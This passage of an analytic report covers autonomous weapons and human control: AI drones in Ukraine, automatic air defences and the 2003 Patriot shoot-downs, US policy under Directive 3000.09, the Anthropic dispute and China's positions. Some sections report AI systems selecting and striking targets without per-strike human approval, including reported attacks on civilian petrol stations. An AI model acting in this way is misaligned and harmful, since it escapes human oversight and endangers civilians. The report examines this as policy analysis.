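- **The code.** Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted and that its code showed which types of object the drone would recognise and attack. This is the strongest evidence, but it depends on the word of one side in the war.

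Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the modules inside, which Nvidia identified from the pictures. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Bondar told Kramer that the module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a more cautious claim than that AI chose the target in this attack. Independent experts would need to examine the attacking drone's code, and ideally its recorded video, to determine whether it did. It is also unclear why Russia chose petrol stations for its tests.

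Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. A Ukrainian manufacturer claims ten autonomous quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report. The drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered near the front line. If the claim is true, this one-off test left far more to software than the Zaporizhzhia strike did, because people chose the area but did not limit the type of target.

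### What each side says and does

Ukrainian forces say that people should decide whether to attack and be able to override the software, but they want as much autonomy as possible in everything else, from gathering intelligence to flying the drone. When CSIS published its study in March 2025, Ukraine had no law or policy defining an autonomous weapon, so it was unclear whether approving a whole mission would count as a human decision to attack. Bondar said at the time that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

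Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. He said that it targeted fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. The tests conflict with Ukraine's stated position if that position requires a person to approve each strike, but not if it allows a commander to approve a mission against certain types of target in a certain area.

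Russia has said in UN talks that people should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. This position allows almost any practice short of abandoning control. Ukrainian air defence experts say Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniya drones in May 2026, a few months after it started testing autonomous targeting on another fixed-wing drone, the V2U. Some V2U tests involved only terminal guidance. Air defence officials in Zaporizhzhia told Kramer that Russia had aimed its autonomous drones there at military recruitment centres and petrol stations.

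Ukrainian officials make similar claims about Russia's larger drones. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov said that a version of the Shahed called the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine's military intelligence agency was more careful about an Nvidia module in a Geran drone, saying it believed the module could enable target recognition and terminal guidance, UNITED24 Media reports. The module is evidence of what the drone might be able to do, but establishing who chooses the targets would require knowing what software it runs and how Russia uses it.

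If the accounts of both sides' tests are accurate, the tests differed mainly in what people told the drones to attack. A fuel depot that supplies an army is a military objective, while a petrol station that serves a city usually isn't. Both sides gave up human approval of each strike in these tests, but commanders still set the type of target and can be held responsible for that choice.

### Plans for robot forces

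*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Fedorov called for a new "Army of Robots" and said that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. He was no longer defence minister, so his call doesn't commit the government. But it fits the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with machines, which officers and manufacturers described to Bondar. His figure isn't directly comparable with the ministry's statement in January that drones destroyed more than 80 per cent of enemy targets, because many strikes don't destroy anything.

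People can still choose the targets when robots carry out an attack. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the drones supported them from the air. CSIS reports that people controlled all the robots and drones remotely.

A force of remotely controlled robots is hard to expand if each robot needs its own driver. Ground robots also easily lose contact with their drivers. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine uses ground robots to deliver supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and attack, but that the robots remain experimental, partly because of communication problems. They consider small teams of people and machines more practical for now than autonomous swarms.

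Ukrainian companies are working to reduce the number of operators their drones need. One of them, The Fourth Law, plans to combine automatic targeting, terminal guidance and a system that drops a bomb and brings the drone home. A pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then find and attack its target in radio silence. When CSIS described the plan in 2025, only the terminal guidance was in mass production, while automatic targeting and bomb release were still in testing. If the company succeeds, one person could launch drone after drone without waiting to see what any of them had found.

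## Why do defences against mass attacks fire without approval of each shot?

Armed forces let some air defences fire without approval of each shot because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond. These defences choose their own targets and have been in service for more than forty years, whereas drones that do so are still experimental in Ukraine. Few people objected to the air defences. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, notes that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought two of them, the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. The campaign's reasons were that these two systems work within tight limits, shoot at munitions instead of people, and let a person override them.

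### How the automatic modes work

Phalanx is a gun with its own radar, used to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. In automatic mode it finds a target, assesses whether it is a threat and fires, within limits people have programmed. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that Phalanx could acquire targets itself but that a person had to authorise it to fire. That authorisation could mean approving each shot or a period of automatic fire.

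Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar to its missiles to defend a large area. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how the crew writes rules in advance about which tracks to treat as threats. A track is the radar's record of one moving object. In a setting called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that fits the rules unless someone intervenes.

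Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because it would fire only in a nuclear war, whereas Patriot works in lower, more crowded air. The Army therefore told its first Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each engagement.

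| System | Who turns on automatic fire | What the crew can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | the ship's crew | the gun, at any time |
| Aegis | the ship's crew, on the captain's authority | a single engagement, or all launches with a keyed switch |
| Patriot | the battery's operators | an engagement before launch, or a missile in flight |

In each case the crew gives something like mission-level approval by deciding when automatic fire begins and what kind of track counts as a threat.

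### The saturation exemption

Directive 3000.09 accepts this practice. The Department of Defense exempts from senior review operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a weapon must meet several conditions:

- Operators must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even if it malfunctions.
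- It must select equipment as targets, not people.
- It must defend a local area against an attack that leaves little time or threatens to overwhelm the defence.
- It must protect an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard. A weapon that protects an installation may stand somewhere else if a network connects the two.

A drone that hunts tanks behind enemy lines would need senior review because it is not defending a local area. So would a sentry gun that shoots at soldiers, because soldiers aren't materiel. The directive's other rules still apply to an exempt weapon, as they do to one with a waiver.

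A second, looser exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, robot vehicles and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor large. A gun could therefore protect an uncrewed boat from one slow drone without senior review.

### A hundred drones in five minutes

Suppose 100 drones come within range of a base over five minutes, and a crew needs 20 seconds to decide whether to fire at each one. The number of drones it can judge is:

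**drones judged = crews × time available ÷ time per decision**

One crew can judge 15 drones (300 ÷ 20). If it must approve every shot, the other 85 get through even if the base has plenty of ammunition.

| Arrangement | Drones a person can judge | Drones nobody can judge |
|---|---|---|
| One crew, 5 minutes | 15 | 85 |
| Two crews, 5 minutes | 30 | 70 |
| Seven crews, 5 minutes | all 100 | 0 |
| One crew, 15 minutes | 45 | 55 |
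| One crew, 33 minutes 20 seconds | all 100 | 0 |
| One crew, 5 minutes, automatic fire | 15 | 85, but the weapons can still fire at them |

Seven crews would be enough if software divided the drones among them without overlap. But the base would need all seven on watch whenever an attack might come, which would take 21 crews to cover three shifts a day.

Earlier warning also helps, but one crew would need another 28 minutes and 20 seconds of it to judge every drone. A drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour covers about 87 kilometres in that time, and a jet-powered one at 600 kilometres an hour covers about 283. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying drones from ground radar at those distances, so the defender would need aircraft or a chain of sensors far in front of the base.

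Automatic fire means that shots no longer have to wait for the crew's approval, but the crew can still assess only a limited number of targets. It can stop any engagement, but if it divides its attention equally among 100 drones, it has three seconds for each. If the software flagged ten doubtful tracks, the crew could examine those in 200 seconds and leave the other 90 to the weapons. This works only if the software can detect when its classifications might be wrong.

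The crew could also approve firing on the whole raid in one decision. The directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, so a weapon that attacked only those 100 drones could still qualify as semi-autonomous. This is a reasonable choice if the crew knows nothing else is in that part of the sky. Unlike in automatic mode, the approval would not cover an aircraft that appeared a minute later.

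Armed forces accepted automatic fire in defence long before they considered it for attack because delay is more dangerous in defence. If a defender's operators run out of time to approve shots, people on their own side may die, whereas the same delay in an attack lets some targets escape.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aviators. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not return the signal that would have identified it as friendly. The Register (2004) reports that the British inquiry blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification system and inexperienced US troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could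 have helped them recognise the Tornado.

Accounts differ on whether the crew or the system fired. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest that Patriot was in automatic mode in both shoot-downs, but according to the British summary quoted by Bode and Watts, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. Either way, nobody corrected the software's classification in time.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order let them fire. By Hawley's account, the missile found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for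 the nonexistent target.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, that air defence units shared too little information, and that Patriot's operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in which it was used. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

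Patriot could stop the missiles and still endanger friendly aircraft because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but these were two of its 11 engagements. In a raid by 100 drones through airspace closed to everyone else, the same error rate would hardly matter. Whether automatic fire is safe therefore depends on what else is in the sky as well as on how fast the attack is.

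Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that the Army's inquiry criticised training built on rote drills and said Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air.

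The crews could therefore stop an engagement, but they had little time, incomplete information and no training in when to doubt the machine's classification. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". A general who asked him to investigate described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, then a minute of panic. Hawley also thinks better training has limits, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

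The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force had already gone much further by barring Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively put Patriot out of action, because ballistic missiles often arrive before such approval can. As it happened, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against saturation attacks and warns that a defence can also fail if operators trust the software too little.

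Human approval does not reliably prevent defences from shooting down the wrong aircraft either. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system in manual mode, because the software would have been unlikely to classify an airliner as a cruise missile. The operator could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

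### Automatic guns and interceptor drones

Units much smaller than a Patriot battery now face the same problem from cheap drones. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount made by Allen Control Systems, for a counter-drone system carried on light vehicles. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a machine gun at them. Allen Control Systems claims that each kill can cost as little as $10. The mount weighs about 300 pounds and can fire 850 rounds a minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026).

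JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* presents Bullfrog as an example of an autonomous weapon. Automatic aiming alone doesn't make it one, because the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons track targets and even time their shots. Whether Bullfrog is autonomous depends on whether the Marines require an operator to choose each drone before the gun fires.

The gun's short range will make that requirement hard to keep. Its maximum effective range is about 800 metres, which a drone flying straight at it covers in about 16 seconds at 185 kilometres an hour, or about five seconds at 600. A crew that needs 20 seconds to decide must therefore start before the drone comes within range. That is possible if a radar or another unit has already detected the drone, but a crew surprised by several at once will have a strong reason to switch to automatic fire.

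Interceptor drones, which cost far less than Patriot missiles, have a longer reach but can need more people. If a pilot spends five minutes steering each interceptor to its target, stopping 100 drones in five minutes takes 100 pilots. If an operator instead spends 20 seconds choosing each target and software steers the interceptor, seven operators are enough. Automating the steering therefore saves most of the labour, and a person can still approve every interception.

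An interceptor that patrols an area and attacks any drone it finds would be an autonomous weapon, but it could qualify for the saturation exemption if an operator supervised it and it protected a nearby base. The directive does not specify how far "local" extends. A gun with a range of 800 metres clearly defends a local area, but whether an interceptor patrolling 30 kilometres from the base does so is less clear.

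### Delay as a risk

The Pentagon also wants counter-drone weapons to reach units faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September telling officials who approve such equipment to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

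Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, that mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the copy tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

The memorandum does not let weapons fire without human approval. The Pentagon said the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so it mainly affects how quickly units get equipment and permission to use it. Counting delay as a risk is sensible, since a base without a working defence is also in danger. But an official who refuses a request must justify the refusal in writing, and the refusal is reported, which may encourage officials to approve doubtful requests.

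The memorandum also tells officials to grant interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, so that units can use a system while others finish the paperwork. That could repeat one of the failures of 2003 if crews receive a weapon before learning which aircraft its software tends to misclassify.

### Does the exemption spread?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has set a dangerous precedent. They say that as armies automated more of the work, operators went from controlling weapons to watching them, and governments came to see this smaller role as normal without openly debating it. The history of Patriot supports that account within air defence, but it is weaker evidence that armies will accept the same smaller role for operators in attacks on people. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers are among the reasons for testing drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine,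 and both would exist without automated air defences such as Phalanx.

There are also good reasons to treat defensive fire differently from attacks. Speed and course reveal a lot about an incoming missile, while a man on a road may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. A mistaken shot at a drone usually destroys only a machine. The defender also knows the area around its own base and can often close the airspace above it, which an attacker can't do in an enemy town.

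The limits of the exemption are least clear for crewed aircraft. It excludes people as targets but allows "materiel", a military term for equipment, and a fighter jet is equipment even with a pilot inside. The text therefore seems to let a supervised weapon select a crewed aircraft without senior review, provided it meets the other conditions. The same reading would let a gun that protects a robot boat select a crewed speedboat. Limiting the exemption to uncrewed targets would rule out both cases, but it would also remove the exemption for defences against crewed bombers, and software would still sometimes mistake an aircraft for a missile.

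Attacks on launch crews fall more clearly outside the exemption. Killing the team that flies FPV drones may protect soldiers better than shooting down its drones one at a time, and software could trace the drones or their radio signals back to the team. But a weapon that then attacked the team would be selecting people as targets, often several kilometres away. A launch truck is harder to classify because it is materiel with people inside. The requirement for local defence should still rule out most such attacks, as long as officials don't interpret "local" to include wherever the drones came from.

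The second exemption could apply more widely even if its wording is read strictly. An army that sends thousands of robot vehicles to the front can protect them with automatic guns there, even with no soldiers nearby and no mass attack under way. Mass production would then extend the area in which weapons may choose their own targets without senior review, although those targets would still have to be materiel.

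Defending cities creates a different danger because people live below. Phalanx can fire rounds that destroy themselves in the air, but ordinary machine-gun bullets that miss a drone fall to the ground, as does the wreckage of any drone they hit. That risk may be acceptable during a large raid on a city with closed airspace.

The case for automatic fire is much weaker over an American city in peacetime. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes December 2025 guidance that gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend military airspace against drones. Airliners, police helicopters and hobby drones may be flying nearby, and on most nights there is no attack. As in Iraq in 2003, harmless aircraft would vastly outnumber real threats, so many of the aircraft an automatic gun shot at could be harmless even if its error rate were very low.

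## Have the major military powers loosened their rules?

The United States is trying to buy and approve AI and drones much faster, but it has not publicly changed its main rule on autonomous weapons. China has published diplomatic positions but no known equivalent of that rule for its own forces, so outsiders can't tell whether it has loosened its rules.

A government can weaken human control without changing a rule. If the Pentagon deleted the requirement for human judgement from Directive 3000.09, it would change the rule. If it kept the requirement but approved new weapons in weeks instead of months, it would only speed up the process. Practice could also change under the same rule. The directive has never required operators to approve each strike, so a US unit that used to work that way could start sending approved autonomous drones to find their own targets.

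### Hegseth's push for speed

In a strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what people intend. An imperfectly aligned drone could attack a truck that its commander never meant to hit.

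Most of Hegseth's orders are meant to reduce delay. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He wants troops to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. One of his seven flagship projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

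Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09 or change who must approve a strike. But the board has the power to waive requirements, which could include the senior review of new autonomous weapons, because that review is department policy and not law. There is no public evidence that the board has waived it. The September counter-drone memorandum, which Vincent describes as an attempt to reform slow approvals, also changed the process but not the rule.

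### The revision of Directive 3000.09

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, and required annual reviews after that. Trump asked for the deliberate adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but did not tell Hegseth to loosen the rule. The wording is compatible with an operator approving each strike or a commander approving a whole mission, because both respect the chain of command.

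Part of the memorandum could support a stricter rule. Trump wants military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. Nobody can correct a drone that is searching for targets in radio silence. Officials could get around this by applying the definition to a type of drone instead of to each flight, so that grounding the whole type after an error would satisfy it.

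Trump's memorandum did remove one safeguard. It rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden and its associated guidance, which barred agencies from using AI to take people out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon may still keep people in those decisions under other policies, and the change does not affect drones with ordinary explosives.

By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without making it public. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public rule, but it may no longer be in force.

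Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears the department will rush the revision. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but Gallego's concern about going to war applies even to reliable ones.

The revised directive may also not cover some of the most important software. Just Security points out that AI agents could soon combine intelligence, plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders, and that it is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories they fit. An agent that recommends a hundred targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon, but it may influence who dies more than the software inside any one drone.

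### Targeting doctrine and current practice

The Pentagon has revised its doctrine on targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Officials approved the new version in April 2026 without telling the public, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

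This forecast is the clearest official sign of where US policy may be heading, but it does not authorise anyone to use such a system. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them, and it includes new material on reducing civilian harm.

The Pentagon responded that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. An official told NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, an operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such statement, and the Phalanx and Patriot systems already select targets in their automatic modes.

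On the public evidence, the United States has not yet changed its practice on attack weapons. According to Just Security, nobody has reported that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous one, although the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Projects in development could produce one, including Whiplash, an effort to build armed jet skis that steer themselves.

American practice has changed more in the selection of targets before an attack. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and may have chosen some targets long before the war. But approval can become a formality at that pace.

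Human approval also offers little protection if the person relies on bad information. Early in the war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. Published accounts do not establish that AI selected the school, and a careful operator with the same data might have approved the strike.

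### A command for cheap drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. To prepare it, he created a team called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army used longbows to defeat the French. Hegseth used the comparison to argue that cheap, mass-produced drones could defeat expensive older weapons.

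Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress |
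| 7 January 2027 | nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | reach initial operating capability |

West and Strasiser described the command's mission as building cost-effective uncrewed forces that can grow quickly, "while winning the cost exchange". They cited cost and scale, and did not argue that human approval slows the forces down. The mission does not cover who chooses targets.

Vincent reports that Congress must authorise the command. The National Law Review argues that the president could create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, much as Trump re-established US Space Command in 2019. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

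The services are moving ahead without waiting for the command. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "fires" (a military term that covers artillery and missiles), and to field them by fiscal year 2028. "Autonomous" may mean only that a vehicle drives itself, so the order alone doesn't show that the Army wants weapons to choose their own targets.

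The plan for careers in robotics could matter as much for human control as the drones themselves. If the services buy drones faster than they train operators, commanders will have a strong reason to stop requiring approval for each strike.

### What Congress may write into law

Hegseth can rewrite the directive, but he could not rewrite a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, along with the existing senior review. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes several further requirements:

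- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it.
- The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The department must collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Some of these could restrict cheap drones more than the directive does. If an operator must be able to stop every drone in flight, the services could not send out drones that hunt in radio silence. Keeping records would also be hard for one-way drones, because anything stored on board is destroyed on impact. They would have to transmit the records first, and a jammed drone can't do that. Much would depend on whether lawyers apply the requirements to each flight or to the overall design.

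The draft does not require approval for each strike, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS notes that the draft does not specify what human judgement would look like. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

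Congress was still negotiating the bill on 28 November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 to 9, but a vote to move towards a floor debate failed on 14 July. Staff from the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time, so an argument about budgets could hold up the rules on weapons.

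Both versions expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That would delay the human-judgement provisions but might not end them, because they largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee.

### The watchdog's findings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its findings on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

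Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memorandum and cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles were not binding instructions but officials understood them to be important.

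The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten are too few to show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. A team that identifies risks may also be doing its job well. The GAO's finding on staff is more worrying because it concerns the whole department. The division that helps teach people the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had hired only three and was unlikely to fill the other posts.

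The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing problem and set out more clearly what its AI oversight office must do and when it must meet. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. This suggests that the Pentagon is adding AI projects faster than it is adding people who can help teams follow its principles. It does not mean that American weapons are attacking without approval.

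### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the AI supplier Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. His January memorandum had already ordered officials to add "any lawful use" clauses to contracts for AI services within 180 days.

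Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's emergency request for a stay. Both rulings were interim and left the main legal questions open.

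The two positions conflict because American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. In the Pentagon's favour, an elected government arguably should decide how its forces use lawful weapons, and troops need to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool during a war. In Anthropic's favour, a company may know better than its customer where its product is unreliable, and companies can normally set their own terms of sale. The dispute concerned an extra limit in a contract, and Directive 3000.09 applied whichever side won. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon.

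### China's definition

China's diplomats divide autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Their 2022 working paper for the UN talks lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The table applies them to an imaginary drone that a commander sends to hunt tanks in one valley, in radio silence.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | yes |
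| Autonomy | nobody intervenes or has control during the whole task | arguably, after launch |
| Impossible to terminate | nobody can stop it once it has started | yes |
| Indiscriminate | it kills regardless of conditions, situation or target | no |
| Evolution | it learns by itself and gains abilities that people did not expect | no |

If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five characteristics, China would give up almost nothing by banning such weapons, because few commanders would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately, changes its own behaviour and cannot be switched off.

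China's description of an acceptable weapon is more demanding. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time. The imaginary drone fails this condition because nobody can reach it after launch, so it seems to fit neither China's acceptable category nor its unacceptable one. Read literally, the requirement for constant control is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require every weapon to be recallable in flight. But it is a position for negotiators, and there is no public evidence that Chinese units must follow it.

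In an earlier position paper on military AI in general, from December 2021, China urged countries to keep weapons under human control and asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Neither paper requires a person to approve each strike.

### Does the party want people in charge?

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have long discussed the limits of human control. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania reported that some expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, has published more cautious commentaries arguing that AI should support commanders, not replace them. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese journal articles, found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing.

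Much of this debate is about commanders, who could keep deciding where and when to fight even if nobody approved individual strikes. Chinese military writers often describe swarms as a cheap way to overwhelm an enemy's defences. In 2017 the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. Such displays show that the drones can coordinate their flight, but not who would choose their targets in a war.

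China's Communist Party has its own reasons to keep people in charge of weapons. The PLA serves the party, political officers work alongside commanders, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers since 2023. A party so concerned about obedience is unlikely to want software that could start a war with the United States by attacking the wrong ship. Whatever its diplomats promise, China may therefore keep tight control over when its forces launch weapons, where they send them and what types of target the weapons attack.

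Political control is a much weaker reason for per-strike approval. A junior operator who approves attacks on individual trucks does little to protect the party's authority. The party may even trust the operator less than software that carries out headquarters' instructions exactly. Chinese military media have long complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

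The largest drone producer gains most from dropping human approval of each strike when it has more drones than its operators can manage. China may build the most drones, but it could also train operators from its roughly two million active troops. Jamming over the Taiwan Strait might push it towards autonomy sooner than a shortage of operators would. China's own interests therefore make it fairly likely to keep human control of missions, but they offer little assurance that a person will approve each strike.

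### Britain, Israel and Taiwan

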